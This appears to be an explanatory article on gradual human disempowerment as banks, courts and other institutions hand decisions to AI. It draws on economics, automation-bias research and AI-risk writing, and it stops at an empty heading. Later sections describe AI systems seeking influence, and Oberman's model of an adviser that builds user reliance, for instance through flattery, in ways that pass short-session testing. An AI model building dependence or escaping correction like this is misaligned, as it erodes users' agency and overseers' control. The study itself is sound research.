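# Gradual marginalisation of humans as AI systems take over institutional decisions

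## What it means for people to lose control by degrees

Gradual marginalisation means that people keep their offices and rights but have less and less effect on what institutions do. For example, a minister can still sign an order after software has determined most of its contents. The concern arises because banks, hospitals, courts, armies and government departments increasingly act on AI recommendations, and sometimes let the systems act without human approval.

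Some AI researchers argue that this process could spread through a whole society and become permanent without any AI system seizing power. Their theory, which they call gradual disempowerment, is recent and speculative. It rests on an everyday mechanism in which people sign off on decisions that someone else has in effect already made. That mechanism is much older than AI, and economists had a model of it in the 1990s.

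### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the legal or official right to make a decision. Effective authority is the practical ability to change the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997) made the same distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, but used "real" instead of "effective". They noted that in corporations, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions below them.

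In their model, a boss and her subordinate consider several projects whose value neither of them knows at the start. The boss can overrule the subordinate at any time. She learns the projects' values with probability E, and he learns them with probability e. If she learns them, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blind would probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. Overload and urgency both lower E, which shifts real authority to the subordinate even though nobody has changed a rule.

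How much a boss is harmed by losing effective authority depends on how far she and her subordinate want the same things. Aghion and Tirole represent that overlap with a number, α, between 0 and 1. If her favourite project is worth B to her, his favourite is worth αB to her on average. When α is close to 1, she loses control but hardly suffers. Showing that a loss of effective authority caused harm therefore requires separate evidence.

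### Four stages of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or make the recommendation that people normally follow. It has four stages:

1. The system informs. It supplies a score or a summary, and a person decides.
2. The system recommends. It proposes a decision, and a person approves or rejects it.
3. The system acts unless stopped. It decides, and a person has some time in which to intervene.
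4. The system acts alone. People may learn of the decision afterwards, or never.

A hypothetical loan officer working without software decides 40 applications in an eight-hour day. She has 12 minutes for each, enough to read the bank statements and perhaps ring an employer. Her bank then adds a risk score to each file, which she treats as one more fact. Later the software starts to recommend approval or refusal, and the bank has her approve 400 recommendations a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. She may override any of them, meaning that she decides against the recommendation, but she will seldom find a reason to in that time. If she forms her own view on 20 of the 400, the software effectively decides the other 380.

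Next the bank lets the software settle the files itself. She sees only the 20 that it flags as doubtful, and the rest go out at close of business unless she steps in. She has 24 minutes for each flagged file, twice what she had at the beginning, and the job may well feel more like judgement than it has for years, but the software chooses which 20 she sees. When the bank drops the end-of-day delay, the software acts alone on the other 380, while her screen and job title stay the same.

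Nothing in the story implies that the loans got worse. The software might be more accurate than she was, and fairer.

The EU's Court of Justice considered much the same gap in a real credit dispute, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA explained its methods to her in broad terms but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case disagreed about who decided, saying that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will deal with a person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that producing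 the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had also pointed out that a lender could not explain the logic of the score to a rejected applicant, because the lender did not have that information. However, the case relies on one court's description of lending practice, and it included no count of how often lenders went against a score.

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and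 observer. The loan officer with her 20 flagged files is roughly an approver, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as a user who deals with the agent only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Managers, often under competitive pressure, therefore move a bank from one stage to the next, and better software does not do so by itself. A scale of this kind can also miss a loss of control. At the operator level, the agent carries out no suggestion until the user approves it, and the officer with 400 recommendations a day fully meets that condition while controlling very little.

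### Where the theory came from

In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano described a slow AI catastrophe that he called "going out with a whimper". He thought this more likely than the stock image of a malicious system taking its makers by surprise. Machine learning works by trial and error against a measurable target, so it favours goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes rather than crime itself, or increasing wealth on paper rather than actual control of resources. In his account, people can correct the targets for a while, but eventually the corrections become too hard for human reasoning and must themselves be found by trial and error. People get richer in the meantime, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

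The second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and a sudden breakdown that follows. That half contains the passage closest to the loan officer's situation, in which leaders discover that despite their "nominal authority" they do not control their own institutions. Christiano's account of a quiet loss of control therefore relied partly on AI systems having aims of their own.

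Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, took that support away. They argue that incremental progress in AI is dangerous enough, with no coordinated power-seeking at all. A peer-reviewed version followed in July 2025 at a leading machine-learning conference under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Both versions argue a case and report no experiment. "Alignment" in them means the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to software. The argument has six claims:

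1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want. Nothing inherent in them guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
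4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it elsewhere. A firm can turn economic power into influence over regulation, and that influence into more economic power.
6. If misalignment grows across the systems together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they could not keep themselves alive.

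The argument depends most on the claim about implicit influence, which is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of this influence is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. The final claim requires the largest inference, from weaker influence to a permanent loss. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, restates all six claims in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but admits to great uncertainty about how likely any of this is. It lists reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help people manage the transition, systems that are not scheming might cause trouble that falls well short of catastrophe, and some people might judge a world run by benevolent AI systems to be a good one.

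### Explicit and implicit influence

People exert explicit influence when they deliberately try to steer an institution by voting, boycotting a company, going on strike, giving to a cause or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Implicit influence needs no such intention. An economy serves people largely because people do the work and spend the wages. In the American figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People also have implicit influence inside the state, where officials apply the law with some discretion and soldiers can refuse an order.

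The loan officer had influence of this implicit kind. If a bank needs fifty people like her to lend money, and they think a new rule is cruel, they can apply it loosely, complain or leave, so the bank has to take some account of their views. Software that applies the rule removes that check, even though shareholders can still vote and customers can still go elsewhere. Even explicit tools such as strikes become weaker, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' work.

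Human discretion can also be lazy or prejudiced, and institutions full of human beings have done terrible things. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and mention genocide themselves. They argue that reliance on people still limited how bad institutions could get, and for how long, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

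In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps better off than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments or a basic income as the share of GDP paid for human labour falls towards zero. Elections continue and public services improve, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are still marginal in the states around them.

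Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. The law might become impossible for any citizen to follow without an AI system to interpret it.

Only the relative form matches gradual marginalisation as defined above. It would also be easier to miss, because the usual measures of success could keep improving while it happened.

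### Sudden takeover and concentrated power

Gradual disempowerment does not require a sudden jump in AI capability or coordination between AI systems. It differs in this from the takeover scenarios that dominate discussion of AI risk, in which one or more systems outmanoeuvre the people in charge, possibly after a period of deception. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, told CBS News for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that AI could take over simply by continuing to automate everything, as its makers intend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that making each system obey its designers is not enough. Lending software, for example, can follow the bank's policy exactly and still leave the loan officer with nothing to decide.

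Concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to gain control over everyone else, is a different worry. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with power passing from people generally to AI systems. The two may look identical early on. In the sequence 80,000 Hours describes, the leaders who adopt AI first become more powerful. Later, a corporate board tries to go against its AI system's advice and sees the share price fall, or an official realises that he does not understand a system well enough to change it.

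At the bank, someone at head office sets the threshold at which the software refuses a loan. If head office can still change that threshold, and lending changes as intended, the loan officer's authority has passed to a smaller group of people higher up. But the managers are losing effective authority as well if they no longer understand what the threshold does, or can't change it without losing business to a rival.

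### Dependence and taking decisions back

People can be dependent without being disempowered. They constantly delegate to doctors, accountants and pilots, and are usually better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that an individual's deference is not in itself a problem, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to hand over authority. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Heavy reliance or a temporary loss of control does not qualify.

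The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model can always reverse a decision, and formally the bank can too. Whether it can do so in practice depends on its fallback capacity, meaning how much of the service people could keep running without the AI system, and for how long. At her old pace of 40 files a day, the loan officer could cover a tenth of the present workload, assuming she has kept the skill. A bank that still employs nine colleagues like her can switch the software off, but one that let them go years ago would first have to hire and train replacements, and turn customers away in the meantime.

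Christiano thinks that people who delegate to AI on a large enough scale lose the option of reversing course. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would then have no alternative workforce, and the AI employees would collectively be powerful enough to stop them from reversing course. Nobody has shown where such a point lies, or how to tell that an institution is getting near it. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to work out at what thresholds human influence is critically compromised, and how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still found no formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the military alone, and warned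 that people might detect the loss only after they had ceded authority.

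## Why organisations hand decisions to AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues expect four incentives to push firms to hand decisions to AI systems: competitive pressure, the ease of copying AI labour, lighter regulation of AI than of workers, and reduced investment in skills that people expect machines to take over. They base this on economic reasoning, and the evidence on how strongly each incentive operates today is mixed.

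### The four incentives

Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resource use. A firm that kept strict human oversight would then fall behind rivals that gave it up, and might not survive. CBS News illustrates this pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the workers' families for years. A rival installs robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, so the owner has to do the same or close. Nobody in the story thinks that robots ought to run the firm. The story assumes that the robots never make mistakes and that most customers want only the cheapest hammer.

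The second incentive is that software can be copied. A bank that wants a hundred more loan officers has to recruit them and wait while they learn the job, but once it has lending software, it can run a hundred more copies at any hour and in any country, paying only for the computing. This gives investors a reason to favour firms that grow this way. The computing can still be expensive. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that operating costs limited AI use at about one in five organisations. The price per unit of text that AI systems process has fallen, but the amount that firms process has grown faster.

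Employing a person also brings obligations such as a minimum wage, safety standards and social security contributions. A bank pays social security contributions for a loan officer, for example, but not for software. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum" with few equivalent costs, but that was too strong even then, as the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores shows.

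Kulveit and colleagues call one incentive "anticipatory disinvestment". If a bank expects software to assess loans within five years, it has little reason to spend three years training a new loan officer, and a student has little reason to choose the career. The resulting shortage of trained people increases the bank's need for the software. This can happen before the software is good enough to do the work.

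Evidence for disinvestment is indirect. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, a survey by a news outlet that covers payments, found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay off a worker. Each skipped hire means one fewer person learning the job. Managers also expect workforce cuts more often than they report them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% said it had, yet 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. A firm that stopped training people because of such forecasts could lose skills it still needs.

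### A game between two banks

Competitive pressure can leave every firm worse off, as a small game shows. Suppose that the loan officer's bank has a single rival. Each bank chooses whether its staff review every lending decision or whether it delegates the decisions to software. The payoffs are invented units of profit:

- If both banks review, each earns 10.
- If only one delegates, it answers applicants faster and takes customers from the other. It earns 14, and the bank that still reviews earns 5.
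- If both delegate, neither takes customers from the other and both bear the cost of the software and its mistakes. Each earns 8.

Each bank can work out its best choice without knowing what the other will do. If the rival reviews, delegating earns 14 and reviewing earns 10. If the rival delegates, delegating earns 8 and reviewing earns 5. Delegating pays better in both cases, so both banks delegate and earn 8, although they would have earned 10 each if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither bank can improve its position by going back to reviewing alone, because its earnings would drop from 8 to 5.

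Now suppose the law makes a bank liable for unreviewed mistakes, at an expected cost of 5 to any bank that delegates. A bank that delegates alone now earns 9, less than the 10 it would earn if both reviewed. If both delegate, they earn 3 each, and either could earn 5 by going back to review. Both banks therefore review and earn 10 each, and neither incurs the cost. Any expected cost above 4 has this effect. An expected cost of 2 would leave both banks delegating and earning 6 each.

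| | Original game | Liability charge of 5 | Both-delegate payoff of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both review | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| One delegates | 14 for the delegator, 5 for the other | 9 for the delegator, 5 for the other | 14 for the delegator, 5 for the other |
| Both delegate | 8 each | 3 each | 12 each |
| What the banks do | Both delegate | Both review | Both delegate |

The dilemma depends on each bank earning 8 when both delegate, which is less than the 10 each earns when neither does. If each earned 12 when both delegated, perhaps because the software made fewer bad loans than the staff did, each bank would still delegate whatever its rival did, but on these figures both would be right to do so.

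Someone who objects to delegation in that case has to point to losses that the payoffs leave out because those losses come later or fall on other people. For example, staff may forget how to assess a loan, or applicants may find that nobody at the bank has the discretion to consider their case. If later losses cost each delegating bank 3, a bank that delegates alone earns 11, and each bank earns 9 if both delegate. The dilemma then returns, even if both banks foresee the losses.

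Liability is also less reliable when the both-delegate payoff is 12. With a charge of 5, two banks that review will keep reviewing, since delegating alone would earn 9. But two banks that already delegate earn 7 each, and either would drop to 5 by going back to review. Only a charge above 7 would make them go back, so a law that arrives after both banks have delegated has to impose a higher charge than one that arrives before.

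Real markets have more than two firms, and the firms compete repeatedly. Incentives also differ outside markets. An army faces rivals, but a court doesn't lose customers when a judge overrides a risk score. Whether an industry is more like the game with 8 or the game with 12 depends partly on whether human review makes decisions better or worse.

### Does human review make decisions worse?

Before generative AI became common, researchers already had a fair amount of evidence on whether people and AI perform better together or apart. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the pooled results as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard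 deviations, corrected for small samples.

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so on average, using only the stronger of the two would have given better results.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. A set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks shows both patterns, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time in each:

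| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software, but their analysis did not test this directly. Their data also came mostly from one way of working: in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start.

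Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the new figure is based on only 171 results because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

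In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better where they divided the work between them. This is only a correlation, since the experiments may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the drawbacks of human review depend on how an organisation arranges it. For example, a loan officer could ring employers while software checks the bank statements, instead of approving or rejecting the software's answer.

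Some doctors and investors go further and argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who check its work will probably make care worse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make this argument in a *JAMA* essay, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. That finding does not show that doctors made the results worse, and they concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the co-authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

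The premise that human review reduces accuracy therefore holds best where the AI is stronger and a person has the final word on each decision. It is wrong where people are stronger. A firm that removed the people from the bird task would see accuracy fall from 90% to 73%. Firms also have to find out whether people or the AI are stronger, while the researchers could identify the stronger one after seeing the results.

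The loan officer's 12 minutes per file cost money even if she improves every decision, so a bank may delegate when the improvement is worth less to it than her time. The pooled experiments also cannot show what happens to people's skills, or to an organisation's performance, over the longer term. When the both-delegate payoff is 12, the case against delegating depends on losses of these kinds.

### How far organisations have gone

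Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. In McKinsey's mid-2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Despite this growth, the share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as the year before.

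The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms every two weeks, but it has changed its question twice. When it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the reported share jumped. It was 17.3% in mid-November and 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied.

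The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey after the change, although nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

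These averages give small and large firms equal weight. Willison puts AI use among firms with at least 250 employees at around 40%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 33.9% for finance and insurance in early May, compared with about 14% for retail.

Firms that use AI also rarely delegate much to it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a more detailed set of Census questions, which about one business in ten answered. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped with tasks and replaced none. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The most common use of generative AI was writing and editing. Sourcing, production and distribution were among the functions least likely to use AI, although supply chains are one of the areas where Kulveit and colleagues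 expect competition to force organisations to hand decisions to AI.

None of these surveys measures whether people or AI systems make the decisions. A firm whose staff edit emails with a chatbot gives the Census Bureau the same answer as a bank whose software decides on 380 loans a day.

### Why firms might keep people reviewing

A sceptic can reply that competition puts less pressure on firms to delegate decisions to AI than the theory of gradual marginalisation requires. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. If firms that delegated were already driving others out of business, executives should have reported larger effects.

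The firms that profit most from AI do not seem to be abandoning human review. About 6% of McKinsey's survey respondents attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and called its value significant. They were more likely than the rest to have worked out when a person needs to check the output, which also means working out when a check can be dropped. This is weak evidence, because there were only 92 of these respondents and they were describing themselves.

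Customers can reward human work too. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14% were earning money by fixing AI output. In the original game between the banks, customers willing to pay a reviewing bank 5 more would have the same effect as the liability charge. But in the same survey, 57% of firms with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29% of firms with flat revenue. This does not prove that AI caused the growth, but managers who see a rival growing may adopt AI anyway.

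Liability and regulation already limit how much medicine delegates to AI. Emanuel and his co-authors complain that both, along with insurers' coverage rules, restrict testing of AI that works alone with real patients. A legal requirement for human oversight could similarly limit delegation in other fields, provided organisations lost more by ignoring it than they gained by delegating.

Sceptics have a stronger case about the effects of AI so far than about where adoption is heading. Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well, and have recently exceeded their predictions. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that about 9% were using it by the end of June. In spring 2026, Bonney and colleagues reported that firms' plans implied about 22% would be using AI by the autumn, and the actual figure in early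 October was 24.6%.

Customers and courts may also find it easier to check that a reviewer exists than to check that she reviews anything.

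## How people come to depend on automated advice

When a loan officer approves almost every recommendation her software makes, we can't tell from her approval rate whether she has stopped checking or is right to trust it. Researchers have for decades studied how people use automated advice, at first mostly in cockpits and control rooms. They have found that people sometimes follow bad advice or reject good advice, and that they can lose the ability to do a job when they only watch a machine do it.

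### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Suppose lending software recommends refusing an applicant because it has counted her transfers to savings as debt repayments. The bank statements in the file show the mistake, but the loan officer refuses the loan anyway. Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag. For example, the officer might never open a file containing a forged payslip if the software has not flagged it.

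In experiments, pilots have both followed wrong automated advice (errors of commission) and missed problems that the automation failed to report (errors of omission). In one study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Studies disagree about which error is more common. Two aviation studies found more errors of commission, while another study found that pilots missed 55% of the problems their equipment failed to report and never acted on a wrong instruction.

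People are more prone to automation bias when they are overloaded, new to the task or unsure of their own ability. A long run of correct answers from the system also makes them check less. Experts show the bias too, and having a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce it. Training has had mixed results. In one study, people made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

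A missed mistake does not prove bias, because checking takes time. Suppose 1% of the 400 recommendations the loan officer receives each day are wrong. If she spent 12 minutes on every file, as she used to, she would need 80 hours to find four mistakes, or 20 hours for each. Skipping most of those checks could be reasonable. Ignoring a bank statement already open on her screen is harder to defend.

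### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. It tends to be stronger when the stakes are high or the decision seems to need empathy or moral judgement. People also resist systems that act alone more than systems that only advise, and they are less forgiving of software's mistakes than of people's. But the results are inconsistent, and in some experiments people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Researchers call this algorithm appreciation.

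People may check automated advice less and less while the software performs well, then lose trust in it after a visible failure and regain that trust slowly. When the software misses a problem, their trust may not fall, because they may never notice the mistake. For example, a lender might learn years later that its software had been missing forged payslips, and until then its staff would have had no reason to become more careful.

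Aversion to automated advice slows gradual marginalisation, because people who reject the advice keep their effective authority. It can also make decisions worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, AI systems that outperformed people did worse on average when combined with them than when working alone, and people rejecting good advice may be one reason.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

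Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can. The operators are left with the tasks he could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

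Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

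Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

She also doubted that people could monitor well. Even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

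When a computer considers more factors than a person can, and works faster, the operator cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring is skilled work, because unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

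Similarly, the loan officer with 20 flagged files gets the doubtful cases but no longer sees the routine ones, from which she learned what an ordinary applicant looks like. A colleague who joins after the change may never see routine cases.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. This weakens the usual business case for automation, that a firm will spend less on people as the machine improves.

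Her five-page paper argues from other people's research and does not measure how quickly skills fade. Researchers have since tried to measure this in pilots' manual flying and doctors' diagnoses. Offices also have more time to act than many plants do. A bank can usually leave a loan application until the next morning, while a plant operator may have only minutes to deal with a failing process.

### Loss of situation awareness

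People can keep all their skills and still be unable to take over from an automated system if they lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what the system is doing now and what it is likely to do next. Someone who only monitors the system can lose this awareness within a single shift.

Bainbridge described how operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Besides the current readings, they needed a set of predictions and decisions to use later, which took time to build up. An operator who has only been monitoring may have to act before developing these.

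In a realistic simulation in 2005, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that identified possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers detected a conflict than when they did the work by hand.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew did not notice the problem. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right, descended steeply, and was extensively damaged.

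Loan officers at the bank could gradually become less aware of applicants' circumstances if they see only the files that software flags. If a large local employer started cutting overtime, an officer who reads 40 complete applications a day might notice smaller payslips within a week, but an officer who sees only flagged files would notice only if the software flagged the change. An annual course in credit assessment might preserve her skill, but she would not learn from it what was happening to this month's applicants.

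### An adviser that can only talk

Unlike the machines in Bainbridge's plants, an AI adviser trained to win its users' approval might gain from their reliance on it. Oberman (2026) examines this possibility mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. He starts from "boxing", the idea that an AI system is safe if it can only answer questions, because people are free to ignore the answers. He asks whether that freedom lasts when the adviser's messages affect how often people follow its advice.

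In his model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time, e, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. That fraction is their reliance, and it changes after each round of advice:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here h is how strongly the messages build reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − e) makes each message less effective as reliance grows, because less independent behaviour is left to change.

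Suppose h is 0.10, d is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance. Their reliance, e, is 0.10 after one round, 0.188 after two and about 0.60 after ten, when they follow the advice about three times in five. Reliance levels off at 0.83, where each round's gain equals its loss. If the adviser stopped building reliance after the tenth round, e would take about 34 rounds to fall by half. With these numbers, people come to rely on the adviser much faster than they stop.

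An automated adviser does not always benefit from making people rely on it. Oberman assumes that the adviser earns a score for the approval each message receives. The most helpful answer scores highest at the time. A message designed to build dependence, perhaps through flattery, scores slightly less, but people who already rely on the adviser question it less and rate its later messages higher. By building dependence, the adviser gives up some approval now for more later.

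In the main example, a reliance-building message lowers that round's approval by 0.1, and h is 0.01. Reliance does not fade, and approval loses 5% of its value to the adviser with each round of delay. The first such message raises reliance, e, from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session, the extra approval totals 0.097 after discounting. This is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does best by giving the most helpful answer. In a 16-round session, the extra approval totals 0.102, so the adviser does better by building reliance.

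The adviser has the same goal and the same choice of messages in both cases, and only the length of the session differs. A developer who tested the adviser in 15-round sessions could therefore find nothing wrong and then release it to people who would use it for years. With the same values and no limit on the session, the adviser would send 64 reliance-building messages in a row, by which point the person would be following about 47% of its advice. It would then stop, because further gains would no longer outweigh the drawbacks of sending more.

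### What a cap or a reset protects

Oberman shows that checking an automated adviser once, at launch, gives little protection. A tester might confirm that people ignore the adviser at that point, but its later messages can lead them to rely on it. Checking each message does not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway.

A cap is a limit on reliance, e, that the conversation with the adviser cannot raise. A bank might require staff to decide 80% of cases without seeing the software's advice, which would cap e at 0.2. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends. In his simplest example, someone always wants to do a hard but valuable task, and the adviser always recommends an easier one. With e capped at 0.2, the person can still count on doing the valuable task 80% of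 the time.

The cap does not undo harm that has already happened. Suppose the adviser recommends in every round that the person sell a house they could never buy back. With e at 0.2, the chance that they still own it after ten rounds is about 11%. The cap also may not remove the incentive to build reliance, because the adviser may still gain by raising e towards the limit.

A memory reset after a fixed number of rounds returns reliance to its starting level. If the sessions between resets are short enough, the adviser has no incentive to build reliance, because the reset comes before it has gained more than it lost by doing so. The more persuasive the messages are, the shorter the sessions must be. In Oberman's example the limit is 15 rounds, but it would be two if each message built reliance ten times as fast.

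A reset does not undo past harm or limit how much reliance can build up within a session. It works only if it changes the person's behaviour. Even after developers erase a chatbot's record of a conversation, the user may remember it and go on trusting the chatbot. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero.

A well-meaning adviser can also reduce a person's power in this sense. If it always recommends what the person would have chosen, they lose nothing in practice as they come to rely on it more, but they become less able to resist if the advice changes. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model is in a similar position when her subordinate shares her aims.

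### What Oberman's model leaves out

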